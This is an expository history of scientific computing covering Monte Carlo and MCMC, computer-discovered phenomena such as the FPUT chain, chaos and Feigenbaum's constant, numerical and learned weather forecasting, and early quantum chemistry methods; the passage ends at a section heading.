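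The paper had five authors: Nicholas Metropolis, Arianna Rosenbluth, Marshall Rosenbluth, Augusta Teller and Edward Teller. For fifty years almost nobody knew who had done what. In *Marshall Rosenbluth and the Metropolis algorithm*, Gubernatis (2005) reports the account Marshall Rosenbluth gave at a conference in 2003. Rosenbluth said that Edward Teller made the crucial suggestion to average over arrangements of the particles instead of following their motion through time. He said that he and Arianna, who had a doctorate in physics from Harvard, did all the work, and that Metropolis contributed only computer time. Arianna Rosenbluth told Gubernatis that Augusta Teller had started the computer code, but that she wrote the version they used from scratch. Metropolis (1987), in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, had called the project a collaborative effort without dividing up the credit.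 The Rosenbluths' account is the most detailed available, but it rests on their memories half a century later.

### Nearly forty years to reach statistics

Physicists took up random sampling quickly, and by the middle of 1949 there was a symposium on it in Los Angeles. Statisticians had an obvious use for the 1953 algorithm too. In Bayesian statistics, a researcher assigns probabilities to the possible values of unknown quantities and revises them using data. To summarise the result, the researcher must average over all the unknowns at once, which is the same kind of problem as averaging over the positions of the discs. The algorithm suits this problem especially well because it uses only the ratio of two probabilities, which Bayesians can often calculate when they cannot calculate the probabilities themselves.

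W. K. Hastings generalised the algorithm for statisticians in 1970. In 1984 Stuart and Donald Geman used a related algorithm, which they named the Gibbs sampler, to restore blurred images. The sampler redraws one unknown at a time from its probabilities given the current values of all the others. Most Bayesians adopted the approach only after Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith applied it to a range of ordinary statistical models in 1990. Statisticians call the family Markov chain Monte Carlo, because each step depends only on the one before.

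*A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Robert and Casella, 2008) attributes the delay partly to a lack of computing power, and also mentions unfamiliarity with the mathematics and doubts that the method was practical. Others have pointed out that in the early 1990s many researchers could for the first time run the method on their own desktop machines.

Tanner and Wong (2010), in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, dispute the first two explanations. By 1987 many American statistics departments had workstations that could run overnight at almost no charge, yet leading Bayesians were still using other numerical methods, which could handle about six unknowns. Doctoral students had routinely learned the necessary mathematics since the mid-1970s. Tanner and Wong argue that the real obstacle was the method's design. Physicists had developed it for large numbers of identical particles, and statistical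 models have a very different structure. Someone had to see that adding artificial unknowns to a model could make each step easy. Tanner and Wong had published a version of this trick in 1987, so they have a stake in the explanation. Still, a standard 1964 textbook supports their account, since it covered the algorithm in its chapter on statistical mechanics but not in its chapter on general principles.

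That textbook is also evidence that some statisticians knew of the work. Metropolis and Ulam's 1949 paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, and Hastings published in *Biometrika*, another leading statistics journal.

Some statisticians disliked random answers on principle. In 1987 Anthony O'Hagan published "Monte Carlo is fundamentally unsound". Even Stuart Geman described his own approach as a research tool and a poor substitute for efficient algorithms designed for a particular task.

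Limited computing power probably explains much of the delay up to about 1980, since few statisticians had a machine like the MANIAC to themselves for five hours. It cannot explain the delay in the 1980s, when the machines were available and the Gemans were using them. Statisticians still lacked a convincing demonstration on problems they recognised as their own. Software then made adoption fast. BUGS, a program that people could use without writing their own sampler, was presented at a conference in 1991, and Robert and Casella recall a flood of papers on models that had previously been intractable.

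The Bayesians' problems were a case of latent demand for calculation, but faster arithmetic alone did not meet it.

### A common language between fields

Galison argues that Monte Carlo connected people working on weapons, cosmic rays, number theory and industrial chemistry. Their fields shared neither laws nor objects of study, but they could all talk about sampling, random numbers and code. He calls this a trading zone, a place where groups with different aims coordinate their work locally without agreeing on everything. De Mol explains that the groups relied on a kind of pidgin, a simplified common language.

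Early users of Monte Carlo methods disagreed about how random sampling related to the equations of physics. Most mathematical physicists saw it as a crude way to approximate an equation, but Gilbert King, an industrial chemist, thought the equation was itself an approximation of a random physical process. For example, the molecules of a dye spreading along a thin tube move at random, so a computer can imitate the process directly by moving each one left or right at random, with equal probability. In their daily work, the simulators resembled experimenters, tracking down errors, repeating runs and reporting results with a margin of uncertainty.

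The statisticians' delay shows that this common language had limits. It let people exchange techniques, but a technique could still sit in a statistics journal for years before anyone saw its general use. The language has since spread widely. Los Alamos National Laboratory lists finance, transport, health and manufacturing among the fields that now use Monte Carlo methods, and gives predicting stock market volatility as an example.

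### How new was it?

Random sampling is older than the electronic computer. Metropolis called Monte Carlo a revival of statistical sampling, which had fallen out of use because the calculations were long and tedious. Enrico Fermi had used sampling to study neutrons in Rome in the early 1930s, doing the calculations with a small mechanical adding machine. The accuracy of his predictions amazed his colleagues, but he published nothing about the method. As late as 1950, Ulam and Fermi did a small study with desk calculators and slide rules.

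This supports De Mol's argument that historians need to explain how a merely quantitative gain in speed changed science so deeply. Part of the answer may be that computers turned random sampling from a private technique, practical only for someone as patient as Fermi, into a method that people taught, debated and improved. For one simulation planned in 1949, von Neumann estimated that a single human computer would need 211 years, with less than nine of those spent on steps that involved no random sampling.

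The Metropolis algorithm has a stronger claim to be new, since nobody is known to have used it by hand. Marshall Rosenbluth recalled that the computers of the time were too small and slow to follow the particles' actual motion, so he and his colleagues had to find another way to get the average. This fits poorly with the idea that new methods simply follow from faster machines.

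## Discoveries made by running a computer

Most early Monte Carlo programs estimated quantities that physicists had already decided to calculate, but sometimes people ran a program and learned something nobody had predicted. The mathematician Steven Strogatz considers the work of Enrico Fermi and his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1953 an example. In an essay in the National Research Council's *Simulation* (2004), he credits them with inventing the "computer experiment", which he calls "a third way of doing science".

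### A chain that returned to its starting state

In 1952 Fermi, the physicist John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam looked for a problem that was easy to state but far too long for pencil and paper. They chose a row of identical masses with springs between them and both ends fixed, a simple model of a vibrating string or a crystal. The force of an ideal spring is proportional to its stretch. They added a small term proportional to the square of the stretch, which gave the equation of motion

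*acceleration of mass n = (xₙ₊₁ − 2xₙ + xₙ₋₁) + α[(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ)² − (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)²]*

where *xₙ* is the displacement of mass *n* from its resting place, α sets the strength of the extra term, and the units make each mass and each spring's stiffness equal to one. In other runs they used cubes instead of squares. The chains had 16, 32 or 64 masses.

Without the extra term, the chain vibrates in patterns called modes, and each mode keeps its energy forever. The lowest mode is a single arch from end to end, and the next has two halves that swing in opposite directions. Statistical physics implied that the extra term would let energy pass between modes until each had, on average, an equal share. Fermi wanted to know how long that would take.

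Mary Tsingou, whom Los Alamos had hired to calculate by hand, programmed the problem for the MANIAC computer, and the runs began in the summer of 1953. One run, with α at one quarter, started the chain in the shape of a single arch and continued for about 30,000 steps. Energy moved from the first mode into the next few, as expected, but then almost all of it returned to the first. The report, quoted in *1953* (Lepri, Livi and Ruffo, 2023), described "very little, if any, tendency toward equipartition", meaning equal sharing of energy among the modes. Fermi called this a "little discovery".

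Early results looked as the group had expected, and the return appeared only in longer runs. In *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and a mysterious lady*, Dauxois (2008) writes that someone forgot to stop the machine one day. In *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics*, Chazottes and Monticelli (2022) treat a similar story as a rumour and cite Tsingou's recollection that the long runs took place at night because weapons designers needed the computer during the day.

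An explanation came twelve years later, in 1965, when Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal treated the chain as a continuous string and arrived at an equation that two Dutch mathematicians had published in 1895 to describe waves in canals. When they solved it numerically, with Gary Deem as their programmer, they saw solitary pulses that kept their shape and speed after colliding. They named these pulses solitons. Because the pulses survive their collisions, the energy stays organised, and the chain can return close to its starting state.

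That answer was incomplete. Some physicists suspected that the 1953 runs had been too short, but Tsingou and James Tuck made this unlikely with much longer runs. In the 2000s mathematicians proved that a chain of fixed length never reaches equal sharing if its energy is low enough. But with a strong enough extra term, the return disappears and the energy spreads quickly. Physicists first observed a similar return in an optical fibre in 2001.

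For half a century the problem was named after only Fermi, Pasta and Ulam. The first page of their 1955 report lists those three as its writers, then adds "Work done by Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and Tsingou". Dauxois thinks later readers misread this division of credit, which the group would have had to settle if a journal had published the report. Tsingou did not write the report, but neither did Fermi, who had died in 1954. She married in 1958 and published her later paper with Tuck as M. T. Menzel, so few people realised that Menzel and Tsingou were the same person.

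### Spheres that freeze without attraction

The theorist John Kirkwood predicted that hard spheres, which are like idealised billiard balls, would form a crystal if squeezed enough. Freezing is usually explained by molecules attracting each other and giving up energy as they pack together. Hard spheres cannot overlap and otherwise exert no force on each other, so packing together does not lower their energy. Kirkwood's argument extended an assumption about thin gases to dense fluids, as *The Evolution of Multicomponent Systems at High Pressures* points out, and many physicists were unconvinced. At a meeting in January 1957, George Uhlenbeck asked for a show of hands on whether hard spheres freeze. The vote was tied, as an earlier one in Seattle had been, and *From Hard Spheres and Cubes to Nonequilibrium Maps* (2020) records his verdict: "Even, again!"

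By August two groups had published evidence that they do. Berni Alder and Thomas Wainwright, at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, followed the spheres' motion from one collision to the next. This method, molecular dynamics, later became the standard way to simulate moving proteins. At Los Alamos, William Wood and Jack Jacobson used the Metropolis algorithm. Their results disagreed with Alder and Wainwright's at first. *From fifty years ago, the birth of modern liquid-state science* (2016) attributes this to the molecular dynamics runs, which had not reached equilibrium. Once both groups started from the same settled arrangement, their results matched.

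Physicists explain the freezing by counting arrangements. Crowded spheres block each other when they are disordered, but in a regular lattice at the same density each has a little room to move. Above a certain density, this room gives the spheres more possible arrangements in total than disorder does, so they spend nearly all their time in the crystal even though they don't attract each other.

This case differed from Fermi's chain because Kirkwood had already predicted the answer. The simulations that settled the argument used only dozens or hundreds of particles, too few to show fluid and crystal side by side. In 1986 Peter Pusey and William van Megen observed the corresponding behaviour in suspensions of tiny, nearly hard spheres. The transition is no longer in doubt, but *The elusive fluid-and-crystal coexistence state in simulations of monodisperse, hard-sphere colloids* (2024) states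 that no published simulation of identical hard spheres had shown them separating into fluid and crystal on their own.

### Weather from rounded numbers

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to test the statistical forecasting methods of the 1950s, not to find a limit on prediction. He needed artificial weather that never repeated itself, and he produced it with a 12-variable model on a small Royal McBee computer.

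To look at one stretch more closely, Lorenz typed in numbers from an earlier printout and set the machine running again. He came back from coffee an hour later to find about two months of simulated weather that looked nothing like the first run. He suspected a failing vacuum tube. But the two runs had begun almost identically and then drifted apart, and he realised that the printout had rounded the numbers to three decimal places. In his account, which Motter and Campbell (2013) quote in *Chaos at Fifty*, the differences doubled about every four days:

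*difference after t days = starting difference × 2^(t/4)*

Rounding to three places introduces an error of up to 0.0005. The error doubles every four days, so after 40 days it has grown 1,024-fold, to as much as about 0.5. Starting with numbers ten times as accurate would delay this by only about 13 days. This sensitivity to initial conditions is the defining feature of chaos, in which rules with no random element produce behaviour that looks random.

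Lorenz then looked for the simplest equations that behaved this way. Barry Saltzman had been simulating a layer of fluid heated from below, and in some of his runs all but three variables died away while those three kept fluctuating irregularly. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, kept only the three:

*dX/dt = σ(Y − X)*

*dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ*

*dZ/dt = XY − bZ*

*X* measures how strongly the fluid circulates, *Y* measures the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and *Z* measures how far the temperature departs from a linear change with height. With σ = 10, *r* = 28 and *b* = 8/3, the circulation reverses at irregular intervals and never settles into a regular pattern.

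He also argued more generally that a system that stays within bounds must eventually come close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then roughly repeat what it did the first time. A system that never repeats itself must therefore magnify small differences. Since nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, he concluded that precise long-range forecasts may be impossible. Forecasters later responded by running many forecasts from slightly different starting points.

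Although the computer also rounds at every step, Motter and Campbell explain that the pattern does not come from the arithmetic. Near each computed path there is, for a given stretch of time, an exact solution that started from a slightly different state. In 1998 Warwick Tucker proved that the equations do produce the structure Lorenz had seen, using a program that kept strict bounds on its errors.

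### A constant from a pocket calculator

Mitchell Feigenbaum, a physicist at Los Alamos, studied an even simpler rule, which biologists use as a rough model of animal populations. It takes a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it with *ax*(1 − *x*), and repeats. When *a* is a little below 3, *x* settles on a single value. At 3.2 it alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799. As *a* rises further, the cycle doubles to four values, then eight, and so on. The doublings come closer and closer together until, near 3.57, *x* no longer repeats.

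| Cycle doubles to | At *a* = | Gap from previous doubling | Previous gap ÷ this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 values | 3.00000 | | |
| 4 values | 3.44949 | 0.44949 | |
| 8 values | 3.54409 | 0.09460 | 4.75 |
| 16 values | 3.56441 | 0.02032 | 4.66 |

In August 1975 Feigenbaum programmed an HP-65 pocket calculator to find these points. Wolfram (2019), in *Mitchell Feigenbaum (1944–2019), 4.66920160910299067185320382…*, writes that the fifth took 30 seconds and the sixth took minutes. While he waited, Feigenbaum noticed that the gaps between the values he already had were shrinking by a nearly constant factor. In October he tried a rule based on the sine function and got the same factor to three digits. His colleague Paul Stein wanted more digits before drawing conclusions, so Feigenbaum used one of the laboratory's large computers. Both rules gave 4.6692, and then agreed to 11 digits.

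The reason, as Feigenbaum explains in *Universal Behavior in Nonlinear Systems*, is that each doubling repeats the previous one on a smaller scale. Applying the rule twice gives a curve whose middle is a small, upside-down copy of the original hump. After many doublings, only the shape at the very top of the hump matters, and nearly every smooth hump looks the same there.

Stein, his brother Myron and Nicholas Metropolis had already studied such rules on Los Alamos computers. In a 1971 report, they described the doublings and observed that different rules gave the same pattern, but they did not find the constant. Their computers were far more powerful than an HP-65 and could have calculated it, but they did not ask how fast the gaps shrank. In France, Pierre Coullet and Charles Tresser independently found the same regularity with a desktop machine.

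Two journals rejected Feigenbaum's work before a third published it in 1978. He became famous the following year, when Albert Libchaber in Paris reported the same sequence of doublings in heated liquid helium. A full mathematical proof took about a decade.

### How much did the computer contribute?

Henri Poincaré had encountered chaos in the late 1880s without a computer. While studying three bodies that attract each other, he found that small initial differences could become very large. He described a tangle of curves so complex that he did not try to draw it. Many of his contemporaries dismissed such results as oddities, a "gallery of monsters". Alan Turing also remarked on the effect of small initial errors 13 years before Lorenz's paper, according to *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013).

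Motter and Campbell reply that chaos generally resists direct mathematical analysis, so researchers could not take Poincaré's insight much further until they could experiment on a computer. Computers also helped by producing pictures. Around 1920 the French mathematicians Pierre Fatou and Gaston Julia studied what happens when one repeatedly applies a formula to its own result, a subject that mathematicians then largely neglected for some sixty years. Lars Ahlfors, a leading expert in that branch of mathematics, had read their work as a young man, but he said he understood what they had in mind only when he saw computer pictures in old age.

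This explains why progress stalled for so long, but chaos drew little attention even after computers made it visible. Yoshisuke Ueda saw it on an analogue computer in Japan in 1961, but few others were interested. Lorenz's paper had fewer than 20 citations after 12 years. Mathematicians and physicists learned of chaos mainly through a 1975 theorem by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke, which also gave it its name. The other findings also needed outside support to be accepted. Kirkwood's theory supported the hard-sphere result, and the helium experiment supported Feigenbaum's.

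Some of these calculations could have been done by hand. At Nordhaus's estimated speed for hand calculation, one person could have done the multiplications for Lorenz's main run of 6,000 steps in about half a year. Oscar Lanford, who proved many of Feigenbaum's conjectures, thought the theory could have come much earlier "if anyone had suspected that there was anything worth studying". The 30,000-step run of Fermi's chain needed nearly a million squarings, which would have taken one person about ten years. The Army's hundred human computers could have finished them in about five weeks. Nobody would have assigned them to a question whose answer seemed obvious, but electronic computers reduced the labor enough to make checking worthwhile.

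By a stricter standard, a discovery is owed to the computer alone only if nobody predicted it, nobody could realistically have done the calculation by hand, and scientists accepted it because independent programs agreed, before any theory or experiment supported it. The hard-sphere result had been predicted, and people could realistically have done the calculations for Lorenz's equations and Feigenbaum's constant by hand. Fermi's chain comes closest, but repeated runs could establish only how its equations behave. Physicists needed the optical fibre experiment to learn whether anything in nature behaves the same way.

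## How long weather prediction took to become dependable

Weather forecasting is useful only if it is right day after day, whereas a few runs of a program can be enough for a discovery. Forecasters can check every forecast against the weather that follows, so the time from first demonstration to dependable use is easier to measure than in most sciences. Meteorologists first computed a forecast electronically in 1950, began routine computer forecasting in 1955 and found the forecasts useful from about 1958. Reliable forecasts for a week ahead took several more decades.

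### Richardson's forecast

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed measuring the state of the atmosphere and using the laws of physics to calculate how it would change. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, tried this by hand while serving with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War. Morone and Gillis, in *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, write that he needed six weeks to compute the change in pressure at a single point over six hours. His answer, published in 1922, was a rise of 145 millibars. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,000 millibars, and even a severe storm usually changes it by only a few tens of millibars in a day.

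Lynch (2004) finds in *Richardson's Forecast* that the arithmetic was correct. Pressure at the ground rises when more air flows into the column above than flows out, and these two large flows nearly cancel. Lynch gives the example of a square of land 15 kilometres across. If the wind keeps entering on one side just one metre per second faster than it leaves on the other, the pressure doubles in about four hours.

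In the real atmosphere, extra air pushes outward as soon as it builds up, so the buildup does not continue. This sets off fast oscillations that meteorologists call gravity waves. Richardson's wind and pressure data were slightly out of balance, so the rate of change he calculated mostly reflected these waves. He assumed that this rate would hold for six hours, so his forecast would have been wrong even with a faster computer.

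Later meteorologists found two remedies. They could adjust the starting data until wind and pressure balanced, or change the equations so that gravity waves could not occur. Jule Charney, who led the weather project that John von Neumann had started at Princeton, chose to change the equations.

### The time-step limit

Charney's choice also made the calculation much shorter. In a simple grid calculation, each point affects only its neighbours during one time step. If a wave travels farther than one grid spacing in that time, the calculation cannot keep up with it, and errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy published the limit in 1928. In its simplest form it is

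*longest time step = grid spacing ÷ speed of the fastest wave*

and in practice the step has to be somewhat shorter. Gravity waves travel at about 300 metres per second. If the points are 100 kilometres apart, the step can last at most 333 seconds, and at 50 kilometres the limit falls to 167. The finer grid also has four times as many points over the same area. Halving the horizontal spacing therefore costs about eight times as much computing, even if the number of layers stays the same.

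Charney, Fjörtoft and von Neumann (1950) estimated in *Numerical Integration of the Barotropic Vorticity Equation* that equations allowing gravity waves would have required time steps of 15 minutes or less, or nearly 100 steps for a one-day forecast. With their simplified equations, steps of one, two and three hours gave practically identical results, so eight three-hour steps were enough.

### Four forecasts on ENIAC

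The model they used treated the atmosphere as a single layer and relied on one law, that moving air keeps its absolute vorticity. Vorticity measures how fast air spins around a vertical axis. Absolute vorticity includes the spin that the air has because the Earth is turning:

*absolute vorticity = spin relative to the ground + spin due to the Earth's rotation*

The second term grows toward the North Pole, so air that moves north must lose some of its spin relative to the ground.

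The team forecast the height at which the pressure is 500 millibars, which is about five and a half kilometres up. Wind at that level blows roughly along lines of equal height, and it blows faster where the lines are closer together. A map of heights is therefore enough to work out both the wind and its spin. The calculation had five steps:

1. Read the heights from a weather map at 19 × 16 points, up to 736 kilometres apart.
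2. Work out the wind and the absolute vorticity from the differences between neighbouring heights.
3. Calculate how fast the wind is carrying vorticity toward or away from each point.
4. Find the rate of height change, over the whole grid, that matches those changes in vorticity.
5. Move the heights forward by one time step and go back to step 2, until 24 hours have passed.

In March 1950, five meteorologists went to the Army's laboratory in Maryland to use its computer, ENIAC, and worked for 33 days and nights with only brief interruptions. They produced four forecasts for dates in early 1949, for which they already knew the weather. Each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to produce. ENIAC could hold only about ten numbers in its working memory, so the team stored intermediate results on about 100,000 punched cards. The forecasts required a million multiplications and divisions. ENIAC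 could do a million multiplications in less than an hour, but handling the cards took up most of the time. Two years later, Charney's group repeated one of the forecasts on its own new computer in five minutes.

Charney and his colleagues judged their results by eye. They called the first forecast "uniformly poor" because it moved a deep storm over the United States too slowly and distorted its shape, but they saw good features in the others. *The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) repeated the calculations using a modern reconstruction of the 1949 weather and compared the resulting forecasts with one that assumed no change. In this table, the root-mean-square error is the typical error in height, and the S1 score measures errors in the slope of the height surface, which determines the wind. Lower numbers are better.

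| Forecast from | Height error, computer (m) | Height error, no change (m) | S1, computer | S1, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 1949 | 113 | 95 | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January 1949 | 99 | 115 | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January 1949 | 93 | 89 | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February 1949 | 82 | 81 | 39 | 50 |

A forecast that assumed no change was more accurate than the computer's on height in three of the four cases, though by only a metre in the last. The computer was more accurate on slope in all four, but by only one point in the first.

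Lynch then reran the forecasts with a version of the equation that kept a small term the 1950 team had dropped. The height errors fell to 107, 89, 88 and 72 metres, and the computer's forecast was now the better one in three cases out of four. This improvement did not depend on a faster machine, but speed helped indirectly, because few people have time to try out alternative equations when each forecast takes a day.

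### From service to usefulness

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) dates the first real-time computer forecasts to Stockholm in 1954. That July, the US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy set up a joint unit, which began routine forecasting in May 1955 and soon issued forecasts twice a day using an IBM 701. According to Morone and Gillis, these forecasts could not match those made by hand.

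The unit had started with a three-layer model, which was in principle more realistic than the single layer Charney had used. The early multi-layer models performed poorly, so forecasters went back to one layer, which they found useful for almost a decade. The unit's first director recalled that the unit had reduced a distortion in the southern part of its maps by switching to the form of the equation that Lynch later tested. By 1958 the forecasts were useful and steadily improving.

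Useful forecasts came eight years after the ENIAC runs. Slow computers explain little of the delay after 1952, because by then a one-day forecast took only five minutes to compute. Forecasters still had to find the errors in their models, and issuing daily forecasts gave them evidence of those errors and a reason to find them quickly.

Weather models became more complex as computers became more powerful. The US service introduced a six-layer model in 1966, using equations much closer to Richardson's, and its first global model in 1974. But around 1970, forecasts for more than one day ahead were still of doubtful use, according to ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020).

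### A day per decade

Meteorologists usually track progress with a measure called the anomaly correlation. They take the forecast and observed heights of the 500-millibar surface, subtract the normal height for the time of year from each, and calculate how closely the two sets of departures match. They consider a forecast useful above 60 percent and highly accurate above 80 percent.

Bauer and colleagues report that, by this measure, forecasts three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of lead time per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Lynch (2010), in *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, wrote that forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) were useful to about day eight on average. ECMWF has issued forecasts since 1979 and leads the field on most scores.

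Weather forecasts are still improving. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that an upgrade in November 2024 improved ECMWF's main physics-based forecasts of the upper air more than any other upgrade since 2011.

### Computers, observations and methods

Nobody has a reliable breakdown of what produced this gain. Bauer and colleagues explain that the causes depend on each other, because a better model makes it easier to use more observations, which in turn improve the forecast. But some evidence partly separates the causes' effects.

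To isolate the effect of observations, ECMWF ran forecasts for many different years with the same version of its system, from 2006 and 2007. The anomaly correlation of these forecasts rose by about 1.5 percent per decade from 2001, most likely because the observations had improved. This may understate what observations contributed, since newer software can get more out of the same data.

Forecasters turn observations into a starting point by data assimilation, which combines them with a recent short-range forecast and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. Suppose the earlier forecast puts the temperature somewhere at 10°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 13°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the errors are independent, the best estimate is

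*(10/2² + 13/1²) ÷ (1/2² + 1/1²) = 12.4°C*

with a typical error of about 0.9 degrees, smaller than either source had alone. ECMWF does this for the whole atmosphere together, using some ten million observations a day. In 1997 it introduced a method that also takes account of when each observation was made. The system repeatedly adjusts the starting state and reruns the model, about 100 times for a 12-hour period, until the simulated weather fits the observations as well as possible.

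ECMWF and its partners spent more than ten years developing this method. Its effect is clearest in the southern hemisphere, where forecasts had long been worse than in the north but caught up after 1999. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to better use of satellite data. Satellites had supplied vast amounts of data since the 1980s, but forecasters had lacked a way to use it and the computing power to run the model so many times.

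Forecasters responded to Lorenz's discovery by running the model many times from slightly different starting states, and they call each set of runs an ensemble. They also vary the model's approximations at random between runs. ECMWF and the US service have produced ensembles routinely since the early 1990s. If 36 out of 51 runs produce rain, the chance of rain is about 70 percent. Averaging the runs removes details that nobody can predict, which extends useful forecasts toward two weeks. Much of the benefit, though, is that users learn how far to trust a particular forecast, which the score of a single forecast does not measure.

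Each of these advances used more computing. Available computing power rose about tenfold every five years from the 1980s, or a hundredfold for each extra day of lead time. Forecasters used some of this power for finer grids. Under the eightfold rule, going from the 736-kilometre grid of 1950 to the 16-kilometre grid of ECMWF's 2015 model multiplies the work for each layer by nearly 100,000, although modern methods treat fast waves separately, which let the 2015 model take longer steps of ten minutes. But the 2024 upgrade owed much to better methods, including the use of temperature readings from near the ground and a new way of representing uncertainty in the model. Computing was necessary throughout, but the record does not show that it produced most of the gain.

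### Learned weather models

Since about 2022 forecasters have had a different kind of model, the learned weather model. It is a neural network, a program with many adjustable values. During training, the program receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state some hours later, and an automatic procedure adjusts the values to reduce the error. This is repeated over decades of past weather. To make a forecast, the program predicts the next state from the current one, then uses that prediction as input to predict the state after that.

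The training records are partly the product of simulation. They come from reanalysis, in which meteorologists apply modern data assimilation to old observations and use a physics-based model to fill the gaps. Most learned models also start each forecast from a state estimated by a physics-based system. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes work at ECMWF on forecasting directly from observations, which is still at the research stage.

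The time-step limit does not apply to learned models, because they do not solve the equations by passing small changes between neighbouring points. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext Cyclones* advances the forecast six hours at a time, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps, compared with the 2,160 that ECMWF's 2015 model would have needed.

*M-ENIAC* (Brecht and Bihlo, 2023) reports that researchers tried neural networks in meteorology as early as the 1990s and that a neural network had recently outperformed ECMWF's physics-based model. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) then presented a machine-learning ensemble that beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 measures and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes.

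ECMWF put its own learned model into service on 25 February 2025 and an ensemble version on 1 July. Haiden and Chevallier find that its errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics-based system's. The learned model predicts the position of tropical cyclones better but makes the storms too weak. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, describes the ECMWF learned model's 2025 forecasts of hurricane strength as worse than using past averages. In August 2026 ECMWF added a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it does not yet cover the ensemble.

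Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model to predict both the path and strength of storms, using nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. The US National Hurricane Center began using the model in 2025. That year it helped forecasters warn Jamaica that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and come ashore there. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, a gain that used to take about a decade. In the 2026 season the model ran 1,000 scenarios for each storm, up from 50.

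The 2026 results support this for storm tracks. Lowry reports that through 6 September, the model's five-day track forecasts were up to 30 percent more accurate than the center's official ones, while the two were about equally accurate on strength. In October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, when conventional models pointed toward Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the center's forecast, which blends several models, was better on the storm's strength. Learned models' forecasts can also change sharply from one run to the next, and human forecasters smooth out these jumps because people plan evacuations around the forecast.

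Forecasters cannot explain the model's accurate predictions. Its grid points are about 28 kilometres apart, which meteorologists had thought too coarse for predicting a hurricane's strength, and Google DeepMind calls its accuracy at this resolution an open research question. Forecasters at least know the equations in a physics-based model. They rely on the learned model because of its record in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024 and in two seasons of live forecasting.

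| | Physics-based forecasts | Learned forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| First competitive demonstration | 1950 | about 2022 |
| Routine service | 1955 | 2025 |
| Useful alongside existing methods | about 1958 | 2025 |

The learned models took about three years to reach useful service, compared with eight for the first computer forecasts. They had to beat much better forecasts than the hand-drawn ones of 1955, but their developers also had far more to build on. Charney's successors had to work out usable equations, write the programs and wait for satellites. The engineers of 2022 had reanalysis archives, fast computers, a new estimate of the atmosphere every few hours and agreed ways of scoring the results. Learned forecasting took about three decades if counted from the neural networks of the 1990s.

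## How long chemistry took: electrons in molecules and moving proteins

Weather forecasters had useful computer forecasts eight years after their first runs on ENIAC. Chemists waited much longer for two kinds of calculation. The first finds how a molecule's electrons are arranged, which determines how strongly its atoms bond and how it reacts. Chemists had equations for this suited to computers by 1951, but most of them had no method both fast and accurate enough for ordinary molecules until the early 1990s. The second follows the atoms of a protein as it folds and moves. Researchers first tried this in 1977, and it took about three decades of progress before they could simulate a thousandth of a second of a protein's motion.

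### Each electron in the average field of the rest

In 1929, the Norwegian physicist Egil Hylleraas found an essentially exact numerical solution for helium, which has two electrons. His approach works only up to about four electrons, as Casida (2026) explains in *Axel Dieter Becke*, an account of the field and one of its leading figures. Systems with more electrons need an approximation.

In 1927 Douglas Hartree, who later planned the Meccano analyser, proposed letting each electron move in the average field of all the others, ignoring where each of them is at a given moment. Vladimir Fock then added exchange, a quantum effect that keeps electrons with the same spin apart. The resulting Hartree–Fock method is a loop:

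1. Guess an orbital for each electron, meaning the cloud that describes where it is likely to be.
2. Add up the clouds to get the average field.
3. Work out the best orbital for each electron in that field.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new orbitals, and stop when they no longer change.

Hartree could do this by hand for atoms because they are round, so only the distance from the nucleus matters. Molecules have no such symmetry, and step 3 was too hard for most of them.

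In 1950 Samuel Francis Boys, a chemist at Cambridge, proposed building orbitals out of Gaussian functions, which have the shape of a bell curve. He also published a calculation for the beryllium atom that year. A Gaussian is a poor copy of a real orbital close to a nucleus, where the orbital comes to a sharp point, so chemists have to combine several. Its advantage is that two Gaussians centred on different atoms multiply to give a single Gaussian between them. In one dimension, with centres at 0 and 1,

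*exp(−x²) × exp(−(x − 1)²) = 0.607 × exp(−2(x − 0.5)²)*

The repulsion between electrons depends on integrals that each involve four functions, which can be centred on four different atoms. Boys's choice reduces the four centres to two, which makes the integrals much quicker to calculate.

The following year Clemens Roothaan and George Hall independently wrote each orbital as a sum of fixed functions multiplied by unknown coefficients. Step 3 then becomes a matrix equation,

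*FC = SCE*

in which *C* holds the coefficients, *S* the overlaps between the functions and *E* the energies of the orbitals. *F* combines the electrons' kinetic energy, the pull of the nuclei and the average field. Because *F* depends on *C*, the loop is still necessary, but each round now consists of arithmetic on tables of numbers, which a computer can do for a molecule of any shape.

### The price of accuracy

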